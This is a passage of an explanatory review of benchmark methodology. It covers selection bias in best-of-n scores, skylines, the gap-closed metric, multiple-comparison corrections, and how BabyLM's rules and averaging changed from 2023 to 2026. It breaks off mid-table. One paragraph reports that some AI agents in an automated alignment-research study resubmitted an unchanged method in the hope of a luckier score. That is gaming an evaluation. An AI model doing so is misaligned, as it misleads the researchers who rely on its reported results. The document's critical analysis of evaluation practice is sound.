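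The same competitions show how far a composite can differ from a real system. In 2017, the winning selector left open an average of 38% of the gap between the single best and virtual best solvers over 11 sets of problems. A composite of the best of the eight entries on each set would have left open 30%.

The comparison also depends on which data the organisers use to choose the single best solver. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual definitions don't say whether to use the training problems, the test problems or both. The 2015 competition organisers used both, while the 2017 organisers first used the test problems and later corrected the results by using the training problems. A baseline that comes first on the test problems may owe part of its score to luck on those problems, so using them to choose the baseline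 makes it look stronger than it is.

### Why the best of several runs looks too good

Suppose a researcher trains the same system *r* times with different random seeds, and the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The highest score is then, on average,

expected maximum = *μ* + *c*ᵣ*σ*

where *c*ᵣ is 0.56 for two runs, 1.35 for seven and 1.87 for 20. If *σ* is one point, the best of 20 runs looks 1.87 points better than a typical run.

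Comparing best scores favours whichever side tried more variants. Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, but a paper compares the best of 20 variants of the method with a single run of the baseline. The method's expected lead is 1.87*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores. Using the best of seven baseline runs reduces the expected lead to 0.52*σ*. The bias favours the baseline if a single run of a new system is compared with the best of seven equally good baselines, although in practice undertuned baselines are the more common worry.

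The bias is smaller when the random errors in the runs' scores are positively correlated, for example because all the runs use the same test items. If every pair of runs has a correlation of *ρ*, the bias is *c*ᵣ*σ*√(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the bias relative to uncorrelated runs. The bias also shrinks when one candidate is much better than the rest, because chance then rarely determines which candidate scores highest.

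This bias is larger for a composite baseline than for a real system. With seven equally good baselines, nine subtasks and independent noise of two points on each score, choosing the highest score in every column inflates each one by 1.35 × 2 = 2.7 points, and therefore the composite's average by the same amount. Choosing the baseline with the highest macro average inflates that average by only 0.9 points, because averaging over nine subtasks reduces the noise to a third.

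A competition winner also has the highest of several noisy scores. Lindauer and colleagues reran the 2017 winner with 1,500 random seeds on one set of problems where it had done especially well. Fewer than one seed in 200 did as well as the original entry. The winner would have come third with its median score on that set.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown measured the bias in the virtual best solver in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*. Organisers usually construct the virtual best by running each solver once per problem and taking the fastest time. But many solvers make random choices, so their times vary from run to run and the fastest time is partly luck. If running times followed an exponential distribution, ten copies of one solver would produce a virtual best that is on average ten times as fast as the solver itself, even though choosing among identical copies has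 no real benefit.

To correct for this, Cameron and colleagues ran 21 solvers 50 times on each of 50 problems and chose the solver with the best average on each problem. They scored solvers by mean running time, with heavy penalties for unsolved problems. The conventional virtual best scored 5,961 seconds, the corrected one 8,367 and the single best solver 21,350. About 15% of the apparent room for improvement over the single best solver was due to lucky runs. The bias grew with the number of solvers and fell as they averaged over more runs.

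AI agents can now try far more variants than people can. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents design training methods to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small language models. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that the winning score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. They also caught some agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

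The usual remedy is to choose a method on one dataset and report its results on another. Chen and colleagues chose one of the leading methods using a held-out benchmark, then tested it in separate simulated conversations. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost every comparison, so the improvement was not just the result of picking the highest score.

### Kinds of skyline

A skyline that uses the same architecture with full or better data isolates the effect of the data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large models on labels produced by smaller, less accurate ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Their skyline, the "strong ceiling", was the same large model trained on correct labels. The difference between the two results shows how much the faulty labels reduced performance.

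A skyline set by training the stronger model on correct labels can still be exceeded. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 0.894 on a commonsense reasoning test, while the supposedly stronger Llama 3 8B scored 0.891 after training on correct labels.

A much larger model usually also differs from the competitors in training data, and often in test procedure, so the gap in scores doesn't show which of these differences would improve a smaller system. The larger model may not even score higher. Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winners of the first BabyLM competition beat Llama 2.

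An oracle uses information that no real system would have, such as which solver will be fastest, so there can be a large gap between it and the best baseline that nobody is able to close. On one set of randomly generated problems in the 2015 algorithm selection competition, the virtual best was 12 times as fast as the single best solver, yet most entries did no better than the single best. Lindauer and colleagues think the main reason was noise, since the data came from single runs of highly random solvers. They recommended against using that set for research on selection.

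Chen and colleagues use a perfect score as their skyline. It is easy to understand and doesn't change when a better model appears, but it may be impossible to achieve if some of the labels are wrong or disputable.

### Human references and the case of BLiMP

When human performance is used as the skyline for a language task, the figure depends on how researchers combine people's answers. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

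Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the human reference for *BLiMP* by paying self-described native English speakers in the US to choose the better sentence in five pairs from each set. Twenty people judged each pair. Individual answers agreed with the official labels 88.6% of the time, while the majority vote agreed on 96.4% of pairs. The paper's results table uses the individual figure.

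A majority vote removes most errors caused by inattention. If people's mistakes were independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority of 20 would almost never be wrong, so the remaining 3.6% suggests that most people disagree with the label on some pairs. The human answers also helped determine which sets were included in the test, because each set needed majority agreement on at least four of its five sampled pairs. Excluding the two sets that failed raised the human figures slightly.

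Individual agreement is the better reference for judging whether a model is as reliable as one paid rater on a routine task. The pooled figure is the better ceiling for grammatical knowledge because it is closer to what English speakers accept when careless mistakes are removed. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, suggest that the pooled 0.96 may be more accurate, but keep the individual figure because the studies they review use it. The best small model in their review, trained on 100 million words, scores 0.86, which is less than 3 points below the individual figure but about 10 points below the pooled one.

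The language model GPT-2 scored higher than individual people on three of BLiMP's 12 grammatical phenomena, though its overall score was 7 points lower. One of the three is agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, where GPT-2 scored 99.6% and people scored 97.5%. GPT-2's score comes from 2,000 sentence pairs, but the human score comes from 200 judgments about only ten pairs, so the difference is weak evidence that GPT-2 follows the rule more accurately than people do.

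Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, a report should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and what resources they could use. It should also describe any differences between the human and AI tests, and justify the human summary statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model. Anyone who uses BLiMP's majority vote as the ceiling would therefore have to explain why.

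The time and feedback each side gets also affect the comparison. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each human researcher had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents could work for up to 48 hours and try again after every result. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the study as a direct comparison of people and agents.

### Gap closed

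Some papers combine the baseline and the skyline into one number. The gap closed is the share of the distance between them that a system covers:

gap closed = (system − baseline) / (skyline − baseline)

The share of the gap between baseline and skyline that a system closes is 0 if the system only matches the baseline and 1, or 100%, if it reaches the skyline. Lindauer and colleagues report the share that remains, which is 1 minus this figure.

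Burns and colleagues report "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between baseline and skyline that a method closes. Their baseline is the weak supervisor and their skyline is the strong ceiling. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, simple training recovered a median of about 25% of the gap across 22 language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, simple training usually recovered only about 10%.

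Selection effects also affect this measure. Burns and colleagues found that using the correct test labels to choose when to stop training would add about 15 percentage points on the language tasks. They describe this as cheating because the method is supposed to work without correct labels.

Later papers have kept the measure, but some report other results alongside it. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same three models and the same formula. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) calculates the measure from errors and adds a comparison with a strong model trained directly on the available correct labels. If that model outperforms the student, there is no practical reason to use the weak supervisor, however much of the gap the student recovers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that comparing the measure across weak models gave no meaningful insight, and used test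 accuracy for its detailed results.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the fraction of the gap recovered as the target for nine AI agents. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97 on one pair of models and one dataset. On new datasets, their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The method brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

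The percentage of the gap closed is hard to interpret without both the baseline and skyline scores. If the skyline is 90, a system that scores 80 has closed 75% of the gap from a baseline of 50, but only 50% of the gap from a baseline of 70. The choice of skyline also changes the percentage. If the baseline is chance, the small model that scores 86% on BLiMP has closed 93% of the gap to individual human agreement, but 78% of the gap to the majority vote.

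Averaging the measure over subtasks can go badly wrong, as in this example:

| | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Skyline | 90 | 72 | 81 |
| System | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Gap closed | 50% | 200% | 125% or 57% |

The mean of the two ratios is 125%, which suggests the system has passed the skyline. The ratio of the mean scores is (72 − 60) / (81 − 60), or 57%. Averaging the ratios makes a point on subtask 2 count 20 times as much as a point on subtask 1, because the gap is 2 points on subtask 2 and 40 on subtask 1. The ratio of the means counts every point equally, so subtasks with large gaps have more influence on it.

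A small gap between the baseline and skyline also makes the percentage of the gap closed noisier. If each test has 1,000 items, the system's score on either subtask has a standard error of about 1.4 points. That equals 3.6 percentage points of gap closed on subtask 1 but about 69 on subtask 2, before counting the errors in the baseline and skyline scores.

Amadini and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared selectors on 15 sets of problems. On one set, the single best solver solved 99.65% of the problems that the virtual best solved. A selector based on random forests, a standard machine-learning method, solved more than 90% of that set but got a gap-closed score of −19.2. That score lowered its total over all 15 sets from +1.0 to −18.1.

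Even without the outlier set, ASAP would have led the random-forest selector by 8.9 to 1.0. But the random-forest selector was often slightly faster on easy problems, so under a scoring rule that compares running times problem by problem, it came first of six and ASAP came last. Amadini and colleagues think it fair to call ASAP better because it solved more problems, but they conclude that both measures can penalise a selector too heavily.

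If the baseline scores above the skyline, gap closed is negative for students that improve on the baseline and positive for those that fall below it. With a weak supervisor at 0.894 and a ceiling at 0.891, a student that improved to 0.900 would get −200%, while one that fell to 0.880 would get +467%. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats the measure as invalid in such cases and prints a dash.

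Burns and colleagues take the median, which limits the influence of a few extreme ratios when there are many subtasks. Chen and colleagues instead take the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks and count the result as zero if a method fails to beat the baseline on even one of them. In the example above, where one ratio is 200%, the geometric mean would be 100%, still far from 57%. If the skyline is a perfect score, no ratio can exceed 100%. Printing the baseline, skyline and system scores for each subtask lets readers check for small or negative gaps.

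### Winning on most of the subtasks

Instead of giving an average, authors often report that a system beats the best baseline on, say, seven of nine subtasks. If the two systems were equally good and each subtask were an independent coin toss, the new system would still have a 9% chance of winning at least seven subtasks and a 2% chance of winning at least eight. Seven wins are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and the count doesn't show which wins reflect real differences between the systems.

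Testing each subtask separately also raises the chance of a false win. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is at most 0.05. With nine independent subtasks and no true differences, the chance of at least one false win at that threshold is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

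Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, distinguish counting the datasets on which one system is better from identifying those datasets. In their simulation of 100 independent datasets with no true differences between the systems, counting significant results produced at least one false win in 96% of 1,000 repetitions.

They recommend Holm's procedure for identifying the datasets. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and, with *k* datasets, compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The chance of making any false claim is then at most 5%, even if the datasets are related.

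They applied it to two systems that are trained on reviews of one kind of product and then judge whether reviews of another kind are positive. One system had the higher accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of training and test products, and ten of the differences had *p*-values below 0.05. Only six wins passed, because the sixth-smallest *p*-value was 0.0038, below its threshold of 0.05/7 = 0.0071, but the seventh was 0.0119, above 0.05/6 = 0.0083.

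To count the wins without naming them, one can test whether a system is better on at least *u* of *k* datasets. If *p*₍ᵤ₎ is the *u*-th smallest *p*-value, the version that allows for related datasets uses

combined *p*-value = (*k* − *u* + 1) × *p*₍ᵤ₎

The number of wins the data support is the largest *u* for which this value, and the value for every smaller *u*, is at most 0.05. In the review example, the value is 7 × 0.0038 = 0.027 for six wins and 6 × 0.0119 = 0.071 for seven, so the data again support six. To claim a win on all *k* datasets, the multiplier is 1, and every *p*-value has to be at most 0.05.

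When the datasets are independent, Fisher's method can support a larger count because it combines evidence from several moderately small *p*-values. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure on seven kinds of text. Only two differences were significant on their own, but Fisher's method supported a win on at least five, without identifying which ones. The method is unsafe when datasets are related. In a simulation with correlated results and no true differences, it produced false wins in 23% of repetitions, compared with 5% for the formula above. Benchmark subtasks often share source texts or test similar skills, so the more cautious formula is usually the better choice.

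Readers also need to check which system each significant difference favours. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages and, using Holm's procedure, found significant differences in six. Each program was more accurate in three of those six.

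## A case followed over four years: the BabyLM shared task

BabyLM is a shared task, in which research teams work on the same problem and the organisers compare the results on the same tests. The teams train language models on no more text than a child might encounter. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to an estimate that Warstadt and colleagues cite, while large language models learn from trillions. The organisers want to find more efficient training methods, build better models of human language learning and make such research affordable for universities.

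The competition started in 2023 and is now in its fourth edition. The organisers have changed the rules, the tests and the averaging, so their tables show how much a ranking can depend on these choices.

### How the tracks and rules changed

Every edition has had two text tracks. Strict allows 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. Most of the other rules have changed:

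| | Other tracks | Training text | Limit on repetition | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Loose (100 million words plus unlimited non-linguistic data) | Organisers' corpus in both text tracks | None | Weighted mean of three groups of tests |
| 2024 | Multimodal (text and images) | Teams' own choice | None | Mean of four text benchmarks |
| 2025 | Multimodal; Interaction (feedback from a teacher model) | Teams' own choice | About ten passes | Mean of language-task and human-likeness scores |
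| 2026 | Multilingual (English, Dutch and Chinese) | Teams' own choice, with images and teacher feedback allowed | About ten passes | Mean of nine measures |

In 2023 all teams in a text track had to train on the same corpus, but they could make as many passes over it as they liked. ELC-BERT won both text tracks after more than 450 passes over the Strict corpus (about 45 billion words in total) and more than 2,000 over the smaller Strict-Small corpus (about 20 billion). The organisers' baselines made 20 passes, or 2 billion and 0.2 billion words. ELC-BERT beat the best baseline by 0.14 in Strict and 0.16 in Strict-Small, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because it also trained on 22 and 100 times as many words, counting repeats, the table cannot separate the effect of the model's design from that of the extra training.

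Unlimited repetition also makes the two tracks harder to compare. On the grammar test BLiMP, the best baseline scored 12 points higher in Strict than in Strict-Small, while ELC-BERT scored only 5 points higher. Repetition may have partly made up for the smaller amount of text in Strict-Small, although ELC-BERT and the baseline also differ in architecture.

From 2024 teams could bring their own text, which made the choice of data part of the method. According to Bazin and colleagues, the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, was trained on the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and synthetic text in equal parts. Only about 10% of the mixture was speech addressed to children. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, used a regression to estimate how each approach affected scores. Building a new dataset was associated with a gain of 4.8 points, about the same as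 changing the training objective (4.5) and more than changing the architecture (3.5).

The word limit doesn't account for the resources used to produce the text. Some teams had GPT-4 write or rephrase training text, and GPT-4 had itself learned from far more text than the rules allow. The change also makes it harder to compare the 2024 results with those from 2023. Top scores rose, and Mueller and colleagues think better data explains part of the increase.

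In 2024, models could still train on the same data any number of times, and those trained with more compute scored higher. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of training compute was associated with an average score 2.7 points higher.

The organisers therefore introduced a cap in 2025. Models may train on at most 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes over the data. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) justify the cap on the grounds that children don't hear the same input hundreds of times and that long training favours teams with more computers. They acknowledge that richer teams can still do more trial runs before the final one.

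After the cap, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in the two text tracks. This suggests that the cap worked, but there were only 32 models that year, and the overall score now included different tests. The winners' BLiMP scores also fell, from 86% in 2024 to 77% for the 2025 winner on language tasks in Strict, and from 81% to 71% in Strict-Small. A table by Bazin and colleagues gives the 2024 Strict-Small figure as 71%, which would imply no drop in that track, but their text and the table by Mueller and colleagues both give 81%.

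The cap made comparisons within a track fairer, but a Strict model now gets ten times as much training as a Strict-Small model, as well as ten times as much text. The organisers' GPT-BERT baselines also differ in size, with about 120 million parameters in Strict and 31 million in Strict-Small. A higher score in Strict therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text.

In 2026 the organisers removed the Multimodal and Interaction tracks and allowed images and teacher feedback in the text tracks. Choshen and colleagues explain that too few teams had entered the separate tracks, that no Multimodal entry had beaten the baselines, and that no Interaction entry had beaten the models in Strict.

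Text-only teams now compete directly with teams that use images or a teacher model. Any text the teacher generates counts towards the word limit, and the rules cap how many scores it can give as feedback. They also forbid the usual form of distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's output probabilities, unless the teacher's training text counts towards the limit too. Images and teacher scores can still carry information that a word count misses. Past results suggest that this advantage is small, since entries using images or a teacher have not done especially well.

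In the new Multilingual track, teams may mix English, Dutch and Chinese in any proportion, up to a total of 100 million words. They must adjust each language's word count by its "byte premium", the amount of computer storage the language needs to express the same content, relative to English (BabyLM, 2026). The adjustment is small, since the premium is 1.05 for Dutch and 0.99 for Chinese.

### 2023: a win over Llama 2 that depends on one test

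Warstadt and colleagues reported that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, chiefly Llama 2, which was one of their two skylines. The overall score weighted BLiMP and its supplement at 50%, selected GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks at 30%, and MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, at 20%.

MSGS tests whether a model follows a grammatical rule or a superficial one after fine-tuning on labelled sentences that fit both. For example, every sentence labelled 1 might contain both an adjective and the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 contain neither. The researchers then test the model on sentences that contain only one of the two. The score is a Matthews correlation, which is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule (whether there is an adjective) and −1 if it always follows the superficial one (whether there is a "the").

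The last column here is a recalculation without MSGS:

| | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | MSGS | Overall | Without MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (Strict winner) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.809 |
| BootBERT (Strict, second) | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.808 |
| Contextualizer (Loose winner) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.769 |
| Llama 2 (skyline) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.823 |
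| RoBERTa-base (skyline) | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.820 |
| OPT-125M (best baseline, Strict) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.718 |

Within the 50% for grammar, all subtasks count equally. If BLiMP has 12 subtasks, one for each grammatical phenomenon, and the supplement has five, the combined grammar score is (12 × BLiMP + 5 × supplement) / 17. This gives 0.826 for ELC-BERT and 0.814 for Llama 2, and the overall scores follow:

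ELC-BERT: 0.5 × 0.826 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.741

Llama 2: 0.5 × 0.814 + 0.3 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.711

The same calculation reproduces 12 of the 13 overall scores in the original table and misses the other by 0.01, so the assumption about the subtasks is probably right.

ELC-BERT leads Llama 2 by 0.030. MSGS contributes 0.042 to this lead, and the other tests together subtract 0.012. If we drop MSGS and keep the relative weights of the other tests, Llama 2 leads by 0.823 to 0.809. The two models would tie if MSGS had a weight of 6.4%. Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true value could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, well below the 20% that MSGS had.

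Part of the effect comes from the scale. Matthews correlations range from −1 to 1, so the gap between two of them can be twice as wide as a gap between scores that range from 0 to 1. Converting MSGS to a 0-to-1 scale shrinks ELC-BERT's lead from 0.030 to about 0.01.

Unlike the entrants' models, Llama 2 was not fine-tuned for the GLUE tasks. Fine-tuning would probably have raised its GLUE score of 0.84, but even a 0.90 would have brought its overall score only to 0.73, just behind ELC-BERT. The difference in procedure doesn't explain the reversal, because RoBERTa was evaluated in the ordinary way and also overtakes ELC-BERT when we leave out MSGS.

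Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the weights heuristically, but say that the winner of each track stayed the same under a wide range of reasonable weightings. The published scores mostly support this. The Strict-Small winner beats the runner-up on all four tests, and the Loose winner trails only the third-placed entry on the supplement. Strict is the closest track, since ELC-BERT and BootBERT are practically tied without MSGS.

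This reply applies to the order of entrants within a track, not to the claim that they beat Llama 2. The weights matter even more for the Loose winner, which beats Llama 2 by 0.73 to 0.71 overall but trails it by more than 5 points without MSGS. The two tie when MSGS has 14.5% of the total weight.

ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on grammar after training on roughly one twenty-thousandth as much text, and that result doesn't depend on how the benchmarks are weighted. The paper also states that models of ELC-BERT's type beat both skylines on everything except GLUE, but its table shows RoBERTa ahead on BLiMP, with 0.87 against 0.85 and 0.86.

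The table may contain another error. McGill-BERT, the third-placed entry in Strict-Small, has the same scores in all five columns as the best baseline in Strict. That could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

### 2024: a tie, a hard test and three wrong averages

The organisers dropped MSGS in 2024 and took a plain mean of four text benchmarks. This raised the BLiMP supplement's weight from about 15% to 25% and lowered BLiMP's from 35% to 25%. The fourth benchmark, EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), tests whether a model can identify which of two statements fits a described situation, so chance is 50%.

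Here are some of the results, with the averages recalculated from the columns:

| | BLiMP | Supplement | GLUE | EWoK | Printed average | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (Strict winner) | 86.1 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 58.4 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| MLSM (Strict, third) | 69.6 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 52.6 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| LTG-BERT (best baseline, Strict) | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.4 | 51.9 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| BabyLlama (best baseline, Strict-Small) | 69.8 | 59.5 | 63.3 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 60.8 |
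| Flamingo (best baseline, Multimodal) | 70.9 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 52.7 | 65.2 | 64.5 |
| GIT-1vd125 (Multimodal) | 66.5 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Wake/Sleep (Multimodal) | 73.6 | 55.6 | 64.7 | 51.4 | 61.3 | 61.3 |

The two Multimodal entries at the bottom have the same text average, 61.3, but they are not interchangeable. Wake/Sleep is 7.1 points ahead on BLiMP, while GIT-1vd125 is 5.3 points ahead on the supplement and slightly ahead on the other two text tests. On tests with images, GIT-1vd125 averages 52.6 and Wake/Sleep averages 38.6.

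The organisers awarded no prize in the Multimodal track because no entry beat the baselines on average score. Some entries did beat them on individual tests. Wake/Sleep scored 2.7 points more than the best baseline on BLiMP, and GIT-1vd125 scored 6.2 points more on Winoground, a test of matching captions to images.

The average also obscures how little the models learned about the world. GPT-BERT averaged 75.7 but scored 58.4 on EWoK. That was the highest EWoK score of any entry, and most others were close to chance. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100, GPT-BERT gets 17 on EWoK and 72 on BLiMP. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the necessary knowledge, or that existing architectures learn grammar more easily than facts about objects and their relations.

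These low scores are the result of a correction. Many teams first reported 60% to 70% on EWoK for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. Mueller and colleagues think the cause was probably how the software handled ties. When a model gave two answers the same probability, the program always chose the one labelled 0. If the correct answer is always labelled 0, every tie counts as a success, and a model that ties on a fifth of the items and gets half of the rest right will score 60%. Once the organisers made the program choose at random, most of these models fell to between 50% and 60%.

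An error of ten points on EWoK changes the average by 2.5 points, which is more than the 2.2 points that separated second place from third in Strict. Because the fault mainly helped masked models, it could have moved them up the ranking. The organisers confirmed the corrected scores with a separate scoring program.

A smaller error is that the printed averages for the three best baselines are 0.7 or 0.8 points higher than their columns give. The averages for all nine entries listed in the table match their columns. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but someone may have updated a column without recalculating the averages. Correcting them changes no rankings, but it doubles MLSM's lead over the best baseline in Strict from 0.8 to 1.6 points.

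The baselines also show why rows from different tracks are hard to compare. BabyLlama scores slightly higher on BLiMP than LTG-BERT, although it was trained on a tenth as much text. The two models also differ in architecture, and Mueller and colleagues report that LTG-BERT was unstable in training. According to its caption, the table also includes skylines, but it has no skyline rows.

### 2025: accuracies and correlations in one average

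In 2025 the organisers added measures of human likeness. Some of these check whether a model finds the same words surprising that slow down human readers, whether it learns words in the same order as children, and whether it inflects invented words as people do. The results are mostly correlations, for which 0 means no relationship. The other tests, which the organisers call NLP tasks (natural language processing), are mostly accuracies with chance levels of up to 50%. The macro average is the mean of the two group scores:

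| | Human likeness | NLP tasks | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | | | |
| CLASS-IT (human-likeness winner) | 20.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Simple-Diffusion (NLP winner) | 12.6 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| GPT-BERT causal, baseline | 26.5 | 60.2 | 43.4 |
| GPT-BERT mixed, baseline | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| GPT-BERT masked, baseline | 18.5 | 63.0 | 40.8 |
| **Strict-Small** | | | |
| MoEP (human-likeness winner) | 31.5 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
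| AMLM-Hard-Decay (NLP winner) | 8.4 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| AMLM-Hard | 26.7 | 58.0 | 42.3 |

Six of the seven baseline rows in each text track come from GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which can learn both by predicting the next word and by filling in hidden words. The organisers trained three versions with different proportions of the two and tested each version in two ways. The seventh row is GPT-2. In Strict, a different version of GPT-BERT is best in each of the three columns. Combining the best human-likeness and NLP scores would give an average of 44.8, which is higher than any single baseline's average.

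Both Strict winners trail the best baseline, by 6.1 points on human likeness and 4.6 on NLP tasks. Each winner also scores below five of the seven baselines in its own category, so the gap is not only due to the organisers having seven chances to get a high score. "Winner" here means the best eligible entry, but a reader who saw only the list of prizes could easily think it improved on earlier methods.

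Two versions of the abstract for the paper by Charpentier and colleagues differ on this point. The one in the paper says that entries beat the baselines in Strict-Small and Interaction, while the one in the online record says that entries beat the best earlier methods in Strict and Interaction. The results table supports the first version, because no Strict entry in it beats the best baseline in any column.

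The organisers gave separate prizes for human likeness and NLP tasks, and the Strict-Small results show why that was sensible. AMLM-Hard-Decay won the NLP prize but has the lowest macro average of all 11 models listed in its track, baselines included. The closely related AMLM-Hard scored 0.3 points lower on NLP tasks but 18.3 points higher on human likeness. Across these 11 models, human-likeness scores span 23 points and NLP scores span 9, so human likeness affects the macro average much more, even though each has a weight of one half.

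Human likeness also explains why MoEP, which learned from 10 million words, has a higher macro average (42.3) than the two Strict winners (36.6 and 35.5), which learned from up to 100 million. Charpentier and colleagues note that MoEP did especially well on one task, the order in which children learn words. If four tasks made up the human-likeness score, an extra 40 points on one of them would add 10 points to that score and 5 to the macro average. On NLP tasks, MoEP is 5.2 points behind Simple-Diffusion.

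The 2026 edition gives human likeness a weight of two ninths instead of one half, which would cut MoEP's lead over Simple-Diffusion from 6.8 points to 0.2. The two would tie at a weight of 21.6%, just below two ninths (22.2%). The macro averages don't show that MoEP learned more from 10 million words than the Strict winners did from 100 million.

One of the reasons for abolishing the Interaction track also depends on the choice of comparison. Choshen and colleagues write that no Interaction entry outperformed the models in Strict. The Interaction winner, BLM, scored 20.8 on human likeness and 54.4 on NLP tasks, with a macro average of 37.6. That average is higher than those of both Strict winners, and BLM also beats CLASS-IT on both component scores. The statement holds if we compare BLM with the best Strict model in each column, including BLaLM, which had a macro average of 39.0 but came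 from a workshop paper and was not in the competition.

In 2025 the organisers cut the GLUE selection from ten tasks to seven, partly by removing tasks on which models' scores correlated highly with their scores on another task. This reduces double counting in the average, but GLUE scores from 2025 are not comparable with earlier ones. Researchers outside the organising team also make their own selections. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK, the BLiMP supplement and a test of tracking objects as supplementary, because their results seem noisier.

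### 2026: nine equal weights

The overall score in 2026 is the mean of nine measures, seven for language tasks and two for human likeness. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the formula, where *N* is the mean of the seven and *H* the mean of the two:

overall score = (7*N* + 2*H*) / 9

They describe entries to Strict-Small by Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research autonomously. On 8 September 2026 one of these led the public leaderboard, which is separate from the official awards:

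| | Language tasks | Human likeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiushi Engine, principle-guided | 53.15 | 4.10 | 42.25 |
| Qiushi Engine, frontier | 52.86 | 4.08 | 42.02 |
| WWM curriculum | 52.97 | 2.71 | 41.80 |
| RecGPT-10M | 52.40 | 3.46 | 41.53 |
| BabySteps | 53.59 | −3.72 | 40.86 |

Of the ten models that Yang and colleagues list, BabySteps scores highest on language tasks but comes eighth overall because of its low human-likeness score. It would overtake the leader if human likeness had less than about 5% of the weight. If the two scores were weighted equally, as in 2025, it would come last.

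The two human-likeness measures behave very differently. Factors such as word length explain some of the variation in reading times, and the reading measure is the share of the rest that a model's predictions explain. If those factors explain 20% of the variation and adding the model's predictions raises this to 24%, the score is 4/80, or 5%. These scores are always small, so they have little effect on the average.

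The other measure is the correlation between the order in which a model learns words and the order in which children learn them. The scoring program sets the correlation to zero if its *p*-value is above 0.1, and otherwise keeps it, even if it is negative. A small change in a model's results can therefore cause a large jump in its score.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, a paper by one of the 2026 entrants, shows how much this can matter. The organisers' GPT-2 baseline for Strict-Small scored −12.15 on word order, while the entrant's model, SubSegGPT, scored 0. Applying the formula to all nine published scores gives GPT-2 an overall score of 37.4 and SubSegGPT 39.1. Word order accounts for 1.35 points of this 1.7-point lead, even though a score of zero means that SubSegGPT's learning order showed no reliable resemblance to children's. For comparison, the top eight entries from other teams on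 Yang and colleagues' list are within 1.13 points of each other.

Several of the language tasks are close to chance in Strict-Small. Here are the scores of the two models on the tests that need no fine-tuning:

| | Chance | GPT-2 baseline | SubSegGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
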